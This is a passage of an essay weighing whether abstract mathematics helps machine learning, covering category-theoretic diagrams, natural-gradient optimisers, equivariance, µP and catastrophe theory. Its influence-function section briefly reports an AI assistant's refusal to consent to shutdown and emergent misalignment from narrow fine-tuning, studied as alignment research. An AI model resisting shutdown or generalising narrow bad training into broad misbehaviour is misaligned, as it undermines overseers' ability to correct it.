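Anyone could work out this example by hand. The diagrams become useful for longer calculations such as attention, where relabelling a wire gives both the method and the resources it uses. People can therefore calculate with the diagrams, as they do with Arabic numerals. FlashAttention's inventors didn't need them, and deriving a known method is easier than finding a new one. But *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (Abbott and Zardini, 2026) reports that the technique has since helped to develop algorithms for variants of attention.

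Most of the category theory came after the diagrams had proved useful. The 2026 paper gives formal definitions that let a computer manipulate the diagrams too, and the accompanying software can describe all of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and compile designs into PyTorch. Generating fast GPU code automatically is still a goal, and a new generation of chips would be a good test of it. The hardware that later made FlashAttention-3's forward pass about 75% faster already existed when FlashAttention-2 came out, but engineers had not yet worked out how to use it.

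### StockFlow and the cost of switching

Outside AI, the best-known example is StockFlow, a software package for modelling epidemics. Epidemiologists often draw boxes for groups of people (susceptible, infected, recovered, dead) and arrows for the flows between them. These diagrams translate into equations. While working on Canada's pandemic response, the computer scientist Nathaniel Osgood was frustrated that existing software didn't let experts from different fields combine their knowledge. He, Baez and their colleagues built StockFlow so that specialists can model separate aspects of an outbreak, such as how health disparities affect infection rates, then combine the parts into a larger model.

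Baez also argues that conventional software makes it easy to confuse 35 dollars with 35 people or 35 doses of a drug. Unit labels would catch that mistake without any category theory, so composition is the better argument for StockFlow. To settle how much the theory contributes, someone would have to give modellers the same task with StockFlow and with a modular package built without category theory.

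Wolchover reports that StockFlow has yet to spread among epidemiologists, although Osgood teaches it to his students. The mathematician Tom Leinster calls it "serious stuff" that people could really use. For now it is a working tool with few users, which is more than most formalisms in this field have produced. UMAP achieved more, and people could run it on their own data without learning its theory.

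Climate science was one of Baez's targets when he called for "green" mathematics in 2011. More than 100 mathematicians have since taken up applied category theory, and the field has its own conference, journal and institute, but Baez and others told Wolchover that it has not caught on in climate science. Climate models are already sophisticated enough to work, even though modellers join the parts without much mathematical rigour. Category theorists believe that more rigour would make the models stronger and more flexible, but the modellers would have to start again.

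Amar Hadzihasanovic, who works on category theory for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, describes this as a constant challenge. When applied category theorists tell people that their model would be better if they rebuilt it from first principles, they are asked how long it will take. "It's a big investment before you can reap the benefits," he says. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence against the mathematics, since people can pass over a better method because they already have one that works. But a funder who wants results within a few years has to take that investment into account. Less investment is needed when people can try the new method on one part of a system and keep the rest, as Abbott and Zardini's users may be able to do by compiling a single component into PyTorch.

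## Information geometry and whether a theory survives its approximations

Information geometry measures the distance between models by how much their predictions differ. This leads to a training method called the natural gradient, which takes too much computation to run on a large network. Engineers use methods that need less computation and are either derived from the natural gradient or only resemble it, and some of these now train very large language models. A formalism passes the approximation test if it keeps its benefit after the approximations needed to run it, and if the theory is still the reason for that benefit.

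### One success rate in two sets of coordinates

Suppose a one-parameter model estimates a success rate of 0.01, and the observed rate is 0.02. The parameter could be the rate $p$ or its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about −4.6 here. Both describe the same prediction, so ideally the choice would not affect training.

Under ordinary gradient descent, the choice of parameter can greatly change the effect of a step. For example, a model might predict a rate of $p = 0.01$ for an event whose observed rate is $q = 0.02$. The usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the parameter is the rate, a gradient step with step size 1 adds $(q-p)/(p(1-p))$, or about 1.01, which takes the rate to an impossible 1.02. If the parameter is the log-odds, the step adds only $q-p$, or 0.01, to the log-odds, and the rate rises by about 0.0001.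 The two changes in the rate differ by a factor of about 10,000.

The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by the Fisher information,

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The Fisher information is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of outcomes $y$, drawn from the model's own predictions, change with the parameter $\theta$. It is high when a small change in the parameter changes the predictions a lot, which also makes it an alternative to the local learning coefficient. In the example, it is $1/(p(1-p))$, about 101, for the rate and $p(1-p)$, about 0.0099, for the log-odds. The natural-gradient step is therefore 0.01 in the rate or 1.01 in the log-odds. Near this point, a one-unit change in the log-odds changes the rate by about 0.01, so both steps move the rate by about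 the same amount.

The agreement is only approximate, because the conversion factor between the two coordinates changes during the step. A full unit step in the log-odds takes the rate to 0.027, not 0.02. With steps a tenth as long, the rate rises by 0.00105 in the log-odds coordinate and 0.00100 in the other. Martens explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that the geometric argument holds strictly only for tiny steps, and that it gives no obvious reason why a natural-gradient step should reduce the loss more than an ordinary step of well-chosen size.

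Martens prefers a justification from ordinary optimisation. Newton's method uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves, to take long steps in flat directions and short steps in sharply curved ones. The Fisher information approximates the Hessian. For the usual losses it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss but leaves out that of the network. So people could have reached much the same method without geometry, which counts against the formalism on the restatement test.

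### From the Fisher matrix to Muon

With $n$ parameters, the Fisher information is an $n \times n$ matrix, and each step of natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of that matrix. A network with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries.

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, made the calculation practical with a method called K-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it treats the incoming activations and the backpropagated gradients as independent, so that two small matrices can replace one huge one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion numbers to two million. K-FAC is derived from the natural gradient, because each departure from the Fisher matrix is an explicit approximation.

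The link is looser for Shampoo, a later optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes). Write a layer's gradient as a matrix $G$ with the same shape as its table of weights. Shampoo keeps a running average $L$ of $GG^\top$ and another, $R$, of $G^\top G$, and changes the weights in proportion to

$$L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}.$$

Shampoo's inventors started from AdaGrad, an optimiser that adjusts its steps using past gradients. Other researchers later showed that Shampoo can be read as approximating the Gauss-Newton matrix or the "empirical Fisher", which uses the labels in the training data instead of labels sampled from the model. Martens had warned that this substitution makes the matrix considerably less useful as a measure of curvature.

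Muon, a more recent optimiser, is simpler still. Suppose Shampoo uses only the current gradient, a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.01. Then $L$ and $R$ both have entries 16 and 0.0001, and their $-1/4$ powers have entries 0.5 and 10. The update is $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 1$ in the first direction and $10 \times 0.01 \times 10 = 1$ in the second. In general, this version of Shampoo keeps the directions of the gradient matrix and makes their strengths equal. Muon does the same to a running average of gradients, using a fast approximate calculation.

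The algebra is exact only when Shampoo keeps no memory of past gradients. Muon also has a derivation that does not use Fisher information, so its relation to the natural gradient is only a resemblance. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Muon as steepest descent when the size of an update is measured by its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any unit vector.

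Reinforcement learning methods developed in a similar way. A model's behaviour determines which data it collects next, so one bad update can spoil the following ones. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the probabilities of the model's actions can move in one update. For small updates, the best step under this limit is a natural-gradient step, which TRPO approximates without storing the Fisher matrix. Two years later, Schulman and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has the same aim but replaces the geometry with a simple cut-off. If an answer that turned out well had a probability of 0.10 before the update, then under a common setting, raising it above 0.12 doesn't improve the training objective any further. PPO became a standard way to train language models on human feedback.

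| Method | Link to the natural gradient |
|---|---|
| K-FAC | Derivation, through explicit approximations of the Fisher matrix |
| TRPO | Derivation, for small updates |
| Shampoo | Derivation from AdaGrad, with a link to curvature that researchers found later |
| Muon | Exact match to Shampoo without memory, otherwise a resemblance |
| PPO | Resemblance in aim only |

### An approximation that beat the original

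*Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization* (Benzing, 2022) found that K-FAC does much better than the exact natural gradient method. This is surprising because K-FAC is arguably the best practical approximation to that method, so it should do at most as well. On small networks that classify images of clothes or handwritten digits, K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than natural gradients with the Fisher matrix estimated from small batches of data. Benzing tuned each method separately.

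He then ruled out explanations for K-FAC's advantage one at a time. K-FAC normally averages over more data, but it still did better when both methods used the same data. It also outperformed the exact natural gradient on a training set small enough (1,000 images) to allow the full calculation. Ignoring interactions between layers could not explain the advantage either, because K-FAC did better even on a network with only one layer.

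The explanation was the damping, a small constant $\lambda$ added to a matrix's diagonal before inverting it so that the steps don't become too large. Standard damping adds this constant to the whole approximate Fisher matrix. K-FAC's inventors found it better to add a constant to each of the two small matrices separately, which produces extra terms usually much larger than the intended one. When Benzing used standard damping instead, K-FAC did no better than ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

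Heavy damping makes the second small matrix, the one built from gradients, almost a multiple of the identity, so it hardly affects the direction of the step. Benzing therefore deleted it. What remains has a plain description. For each layer, find the change in weights that best moves the layer's outputs in the direction that lowers the loss. This is a least-squares problem with the solution

$$(\Delta W)^\top = \eta\,(\lambda I + AA^\top)^{-1} A E^\top,$$

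where $A$ holds the layer's inputs, $E$ is the downhill direction for its outputs, and $\eta$ is the step size. No Fisher matrix or second derivative appears. The simplified method often made more progress per update than K-FAC, and its updates were about 1.5 times as fast.

K-FAC therefore fails the second half of the approximation test. Its benefit survived the shortcuts, but one of them seems to have caused that benefit. The theory still deserves some credit, because the exact natural gradient did beat ordinary gradient descent, and Benzing found his simpler method by analyzing K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse had derived from the Fisher matrix. His evidence is also limited. He used small networks and measured only training loss, and K-FAC stayed slightly ahead in one setting, on networks that compress and reconstruct images.

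A recent result on language models resembles Benzing's. SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, runs the standard optimiser Adam in coordinates derived from Shampoo's two matrices. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), dropping the output-side matrix raised the loss of a small language model by less than 0.01, and dropping the input-side matrix raised it by about 0.02. This doesn't show that curvature is irrelevant, because the input side alone also matched each layer's exact Gauss-Newton matrix better than the output side did. Both explanations therefore predict the result.

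Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the original theory in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*. They trained language models of up to 150 million parameters with something close to the full Gauss-Newton method. With enormous batches, it reached a target loss in 54 steps, while SOAP needed 292 and Muon needed about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. A version that ignored interactions between layers needed 78, so that approximation loses fairly little of the speedup.

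Each of these steps takes a lot of computation, because it contains many small Muon steps on a simplified copy of the model. With batches of up to 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), Gauss-Newton and SOAP did about equally well. Abreu and colleagues did not test K-FAC, so their results don't directly contradict Benzing's. Together, the two studies suggest that accurate curvature can be very useful when each step uses enough data, and that K-FAC's success is poor evidence that accurate curvature helps.

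### Speed-ups and their baselines

Whatever the reason for their success, these optimisers are worth using only if they beat a good baseline, usually AdamW. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, without using the matrix structure of the weights.

AlgoPerf is a contest that measures how long each optimiser takes to train several networks to a fixed standard on the same hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports the first results. A version of Shampoo won the track in which entrants could tune their settings for each task. Schedule-Free AdamW won the track without such tuning. It averages the parameters over time instead of following a planned decline in step size.

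*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round of the second track, with 13 entries and nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, and Muon came sixth. When the researchers chose the best of 100 settings for each task, Muon had the highest score of the four optimisers they examined, 1.97 against 1.51 for a close relative of AdamW. With one setting for all tasks, Muon scored slightly lower than that relative, 0.93 against 0.99. Muon's advantage depends on tuning for each task, which is often impractical on a large model.

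The second-placed entry was AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of gradients to AdamW. However, its settings phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, and no task was expected to last more than about 113,000. The slow average was therefore barely used, and the credit for second place should go to what was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

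*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW on language models, after tuning each one extensively. Several of the ten had come with claims of a twofold speed-up. Wen and colleagues got the same speed-up for AdamW, on a model with 100 million parameters, just by changing the step size in a widely used recipe. The fastest optimisers in their tests all multiplied the gradient by matrices, as Shampoo and Muon do. These optimisers' lead over AdamW shrank as the models grew, but Qiu and colleagues found no such decline. In the table, a speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as much training to reach the same loss.

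| Comparison | Parameters | Best speed-up over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 billion | 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout |

Qiu and colleagues think the disagreement comes mainly from how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune. They derived rules for adjusting the step size and weight decay as a model grows. The speed-up stayed steady under these rules but soon vanished when the rules were incorrect. Small errors matter a lot because a language model's loss falls very slowly with extra computing. By their estimate, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing, which is as large as the whole advantage in dispute.

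Tests on much larger models favour the matrix methods, but with less careful baselines. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA. SOAP and Muon consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, especially with very large batches. On the largest model, Muon, with batches twice as large, raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8. Khona and colleagues set the step sizes by matching the typical size of the updates, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect, rather than tuning each optimiser separately.

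They also ran a small test of Muon's approximation. Replacing its fast calculation with the exact one lowered the loss slightly, so Muon's benefit seems to come from what its theory prescribes, although that theory is not information geometry. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the makers of the Kimi K2 models use Muon, but finds that its advantage over AdamW is narrow in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The matrix methods do have a practical benefit, since saving even a tenth is worth a lot on an expensive training run, but that benefit comes more from treating weights as matrices than from the Fisher information.

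### Tracing an output to its training data

Alignment researchers use the same mathematics more directly, to investigate which training examples were responsible when a model does something worrying. Removing an example and retraining the model would show that example's effect, but nobody can do this for millions of examples. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining.

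Suppose a model learns the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. Without it, the other nine add up to 36, so retraining would give 4. The influence estimate avoids retraining by using the gradient and curvature at the trained value, 5. The gradient of the squared-error loss on the number 14 (with the usual factor of a half) is 5 − 14 = −9, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. Removing one example in ten should therefore shift the answer by about −9/10, to 4.1, which is close to the exact answer of 4.

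For a network, the gradients are long lists of numbers and the curvature is the Hessian $H$. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give the standard formula. The influence of a training example $z$ on a measurement $m$ of the model's behaviour, such as the loss on a particular answer, is

$$\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss on the example. Reading from the right, the formula takes the example's pull on the parameters, corrects it for curvature, and checks how far the corrected pull would change the behaviour. It assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing the example changes the parameters only slightly. Since $H$ is as unmanageable as the Fisher matrix, researchers approximate it in the same way, often with an improved version of K-FAC.

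In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this approximation to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest language model previously studied this way had 300 million. In one example, they looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction passage in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another influential text described a man close to death in a desert. This suggests that the larger model drew on a theme rather than particular phrases.

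The study also found that a training text's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the question, a surprising weakness in how the models generalised.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledged how indirect their method is. They searched only part of the training data, covered only some of the layers' parameters, and analysed the model before fine-tuning, although the assistant's answer came from a fine-tuned model. Earlier work had found that influence functions for neural networks match retraining poorly, so the team did not check its estimates against retraining. It tested them against an easier target, which is how the parameters change when they must stay near their trained values. The team left open how well this target reflects real training.

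Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tried the method on several tasks and found that it did poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum. They also argue that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour, a more basic problem that better approximations would not fix.

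Better approximations do seem to help with the first problem. Hong and colleagues trained tiny networks on images of digits and compared several approximations of the Hessian. The more accurate ones consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from K-FAC's estimates of how strong the curvature is in each direction. Benzing found the opposite in training, where K-FAC did better than the exact calculation. Influence functions therefore have the better claim to be working for the reason their theory gives, at least on networks small enough to check.

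*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. The researchers trained models on examples selected by influence score, and higher-scoring examples produced more misalignment than lower-scoring ones. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible-looking texts, because it tests the scores by intervention. The researchers also tried a simpler method, a rubric that rated each example for qualities such as wrongness and assertiveness. The ratings correlated somewhat with influence, but selecting examples by rubric did not work as well.

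That tool is useful for cleaning a data set but less helpful for understanding the problem, because the researchers found no convincing account of what makes an example harmful, and the most influential examples differed from model to model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of attribution methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Developers who cite influence scores as safety evidence should therefore choose the method before they see the results, and check those results by retraining on at least some of the selected data.

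## How the tests fare together and on other cases

The restatement, fit, work and approximation tests apply to a method only at the sizes researchers tried. AI systems grow fast, so a method's lead on a small network may disappear within a few years. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computing power work best in the long run, by a large margin. Most researchers had worked as if computing power were fixed, which makes it attractive to build in what people know about the problem. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

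The scale test is whether a method's advantage lasts as data, models and computing power grow. Researchers can estimate this by training models of several sizes. The lowest loss they can reach with an amount of computing $C$ often follows a power law,

$$L(C) = \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}.$$

If a new method halves $F$ and leaves $\gamma$ unchanged, it will have half the old method's loss at every scale. If its $\gamma$ is smaller than the old method's, its lead shrinks as $C$ grows, and it eventually does worse than the old method. At large enough $C$, the exponent therefore matters more than the size of the lead measured in the experiment.

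A formalism passes the prediction test if it led someone to predict, in advance, an observation that rival accounts did not. The test follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who around 1970 called a research programme progressive if its theories led people to unexpected facts, and degenerating if its supporters only explained facts after others had found them. In one of his examples, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate when a comet would return, and it returned on schedule after he had died.

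The prediction test needs more care with mathematics than with physics, because a theorem yields no predictions about the world without assumptions about how it applies. In the grid-cell study, the prediction came from neuroscience, and researchers used persistent homology only to check it. An identity such as the Price equation can't pass the test by itself, since no observation could contradict it.

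### The record so far

The table scores the four formalisms and UMAP on all six tests.

| Test | Topological data analysis | Sheaf networks | Category theory | Information geometry | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Component bars fail, loop and cavity bars do better | Mostly fails: message passing with learned matrices | Mostly fails, except perhaps the GPU diagrams | Mixed: ordinary optimisation leads to similar methods | Fails: users need only the weighted graph |
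| Fit | Passes for grid cells and porous rock, unproven for language models | Poor on the web-page graphs, good on Roman-Empire | Passes almost everywhere, so it rules little out | Passes: the models output probabilities | Partial: real data are rarely even |
| Work | Mixed: helps where holes matter, no gain on attention | Mostly fails: identity or randomly dealt maps often do as well | Rarely tried | Mixed: accurate curvature can help, but K-FAC hardly uses it | Fails: reversed strengths give nearly the same map |
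| Approximation | Passes in three dimensions, too slow in thousands | Fails: trained networks don't behave like diffusion | Hardly applies | Fails for K-FAC, better for influence functions | Fails: sampling changes the loss |
| Scale | Fails so far | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed: speed-ups of 1.1 to 1.4 | Passes: fast on large data sets |
| Prediction | Confirmed another theory's prediction | Fails: disagreement did not fall as expected | None yet | Some: influence scores picked out harmful examples | Fails: the strengths should have mattered |

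UMAP and sheaf networks have rather similar columns, although only UMAP is a very successful tool. Comparing each with its baseline distinguishes them. UMAP as a whole was much faster than the leading method of its day, whereas the best sheaf networks in the 1,890-run benchmark trailed the strongest published methods on every data set. Most of the six tests measure how much credit the theory deserves, so they can't replace the more basic check of whether the method does its job better than the alternatives.

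The tests came from these records, so it is no surprise that they describe them reasonably well. Cases from elsewhere make a fairer trial.

### Symmetry, built in or learned

If you rotate a molecule by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network is built so that its predictions rotate in the same way, whatever its parameters. Designing its layers takes some group theory. The alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples so that it learns the symmetry.

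Equivariance used to be one of the better examples of abstract mathematics helping machine learning, and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was built with it. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) left it out of the successor, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. They had noticed that removing most of the complexity from the part of AlphaFold 2 that builds the structure reduced accuracy only slightly. The new part works directly on atom coordinates, and its training includes random rotations and shifts. AlphaFold 3 beat strong specialised methods in all but one category of molecule. This resembles a work test by people with every reason to want the right answer, but they changed much else at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of equivariance.

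Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran a more controlled comparison. The task was to predict the next positions of simulated rigid objects as they fall and collide. They trained an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and an equivariant one of similar design, over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. The equivariant network had about half the loss at every budget. The exponents were 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.24 for the equivariant one, too close to tell apart. (Taken literally, the two curves would cross at around $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget they tried.)

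Data augmentation made the ordinary network as good as the equivariant one when examples were scarce and training passed over them thousands of times. With plentiful data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead. But Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised arithmetic operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The ordinary network needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss, so slow software for the equivariant network could cancel most of its lead.

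Two later studies of molecules reach opposite conclusions. Both concern machine-learned force fields, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of equivariance grows with computing. Loss fell as a power of computing, with an exponent of 0.14 for a network without built-in rotational symmetry and 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 for three networks with increasingly rich geometric structure. Ten times as much computing therefore cut the loss by 28% for the first network and by 60% for the last. The ordering also held when they measured computing in processor hours, which answers the objection about slow software. Training the plain network with an added penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent.

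Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) found in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* that the advantage of built-in geometry fades with more training data. Their network enforces some physics, such as conservation of energy, but has to learn rotational symmetry from data. They also gave it optional features that encode angles and distances, then tested the effect of removing them. In a network with 85 million parameters and 4 million training examples, removing the features raised the energy error by 8% and the force error by 10%. With 102 million examples, the force error rose by under 3% and the energy error fell by 4%. A network less than half the size still benefited from the features even with the larger dataset.

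The trained network had learned the symmetry almost perfectly. When Qu and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it to a similarity of 0.9999, where 1 is exact, compared with 0.68 for an untrained network. But eSEN, an equivariant network, predicted forces more accurately on the full data set, with an error of 4.76 against 5.24. It was less accurate on energy.

The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had trouble training plain transformers at larger sizes, so they used a message-passing network as their baseline without symmetry, and it got worse when they made it deeper. They also limited themselves to models that fit on one graphics processor. Qu and colleagues used attention and more data. Their ablation removed geometric features from a network that was never equivariant, so it didn't quite test equivariance. Built-in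 symmetry may help a lot over a weak general architecture and less over a strong one, but nobody has yet run both comparisons on equal terms. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, calls for such side-by-side experiments.

The way attention compares points helps explain why transformers learn rotations easily. Attention uses a weighted product of the points' coordinates. In the simplest case this is the dot product, which rotation leaves unchanged. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1, and they still do after a quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1). In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on clouds of points and found that their attention patterns hardly changed when the cloud rotated. The networks learned rotations, shifts and changes of size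 from few augmented copies. They did much worse with transformations that distort angles, such as stretching in one direction, even with many copies. A formalism may therefore be redundant when a general architecture already makes its structure easy to learn, and more useful when it doesn't.

Plain augmentation is not always enough. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), larger networks trained with it did worse than smaller ones, while a network trained to respect the symmetry in its internal representations improved with more data. A learned symmetry also isn't guaranteed to hold on new inputs. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined 410 image classifiers and found that more data, bigger models and better training increased equivariance more than an architectural change designed to improve it. But the models were less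 equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on unfamiliar kinds of image. An equivariant architecture keeps its symmetry on every input, and this benefit doesn't shrink with scale.

Equivariance fits molecules exactly, and it passed the controlled work tests. These results would have correctly led a funder to expect a useful tool. The scale test explains why some of its best-known users stopped needing it, though the result of that test is still unsettled.

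### A rule for bigger models

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has to suit the model, and a poor choice can ruin an expensive training run. Developers can't try many values on their largest models. The maximal update parametrisation (µP) is a set of rules for adjusting learning rates and starting weights as a network gets wider, so that the best settings for a small model also work for a large one.

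In a layer with $n$ inputs, each output is a sum of $n$ terms. The optimiser Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. If the inputs have size 1 and all the changes push the output the same way, the output moves by about $n\eta$. With $\eta = 0.001$, that is 1 for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 10 for a layer with 10,000. To keep the movement the same, $\eta$ should be proportional to $1/n$. The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each word, involves no such sum, so its learning rate should stay constant.

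Yang and Hu derived µP from a theory of what networks learn as their width goes to infinity. The theory suggested a testable prediction that the best learning rate would stay about the same as models grew under µP, but would drift under the usual rules. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. To rule out differences in the code, they also retrained the large model with its original settings. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages, the µP model scored 72.0 without examples and the retrained one 66.7. The µP model did worse on one version of a word-prediction test, but across the whole set of evaluations it was comparable to a model twice its size.

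Of the cases here, this one passes the prediction test most clearly. µP also spread. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists many language models whose published recipes use variants of µP, and notes signs of µP or similar rules in several commercial models. The first proof that the best learning rate transfers under µP did not appear until November 2025, in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*. It covers only linear networks, which are not used as language models.

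It is less clear that µP works for the reason its theory gives. The calculation assumes that the changes in a layer's weights line up with its inputs in a particular way. Kosson and colleagues measured this during language model training and found that it holds only briefly at the start. After that, the required relative change in the weights hardly depends on width, so µP's smaller steps for wider layers are wrong. One form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, happens to cancel the error. In their account, µP mainly gives wide models a gentler start, and a longer warm-up (a period of small but rising learning rates) could provide most of its benefit.

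Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, used a different method to separate the effects of µP's components. µP differs from their standard set-up in four ways, and they examined all 16 combinations of these differences on models of up to about a billion parameters. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to match µP. When that rate is too low, training becomes unstable and the results get too noisy to extrapolate from. They conclude that µP's full set of conditions is excessive.

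Their result supports the theory more than it appears to, because their standard set-up already divides every layer's learning rate by the width. The change that mattered was exempting the embedding layer from this division, which is the right choice according to the short calculation above. They ran each configuration once, on a single data set, so the finding needs repeating.

µP has limits that its users have to know. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) warns that the batch size, the length of training and the choice of architecture may not carry over from the small model, and *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) is part of continuing work to extend the rules to new designs. Still, µP is a tool by any sensible standard. Like UMAP, it does poorly on the restatement test, since an engineer needs only a small table of rules, and on the approximation test, since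 its main assumption fails for most of training. A funder who relied on those two tests would have turned down both.

### Catastrophe theory

In the 1970s, catastrophe theory was the fashionable way to apply deep mathematics to everything else. René Thom, a Fields medallist, developed it to describe how gradual causes produce sudden jumps. Suppose a system settles at a low point of the curve

$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}bx^2 - ax,$$

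where $x$ is the state of the system, and $a$ and $b$ are outside conditions. The low points satisfy $x^3 - bx = a$. Fix $b$ at 3 and raise $a$ slowly from −3. The state creeps up from about −2.1 to −1. When $a$ passes 2, that low point disappears, and the state jumps to 2. If $a$ then falls again, the state doesn't jump back at the same place. It stays on the upper branch until $a$ reaches −2, then drops from 1 to −2.

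This is the cusp catastrophe. Thom's classification theorem covers systems with any number of internal variables. If such a system settles at the low points of a smooth function and depends on at most four outside conditions, its typical jumps take one of only seven basic forms, up to a smooth change of coordinates. Christopher Zeeman, who named catastrophe theory, applied it to prison disturbances and to the choice between fight and flight. With Isnard, he modelled a nation's decision to go to war, using the threat it faces and the cost of fighting as the outside conditions.

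In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) took the war model as typical of many in social science. They wrote that the catastrophes in these models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". They had published a wider attack in *Nature* the year before, and catastrophe theory's reputation never really recovered.

The war model fails the restatement test because one could say in a sentence that a nation facing both a high threat and a high cost may switch suddenly between peace and war. Without agreed scales for threat and cost, the equation doesn't add a date or a threshold. The model also fails the fit test because the theorem needs a smooth function whose low points the system seeks, and nobody had shown that a nation has one. The model does predict that jumps happen at different places on the way up and the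 way down, but anyone who drew an S-shaped curve would have predicted the same.

The same theorem worked well in optics. Light follows paths whose travel time doesn't change under small variations, so there is a smooth function to which the theorem applies. Physicists used it to classify caustics, such as the bright curves sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool, and to calculate the fine patterns of light around them. The mathematics was equally elegant in both applications, but only the optics problem had the structure the theorem needs.

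The tests succeed here, but the case is easy. The restatement test is close to Sussmann and Zahler's own objection, so its agreement with them is hardly independent evidence that it works.

### Which tests separated tools from restatements

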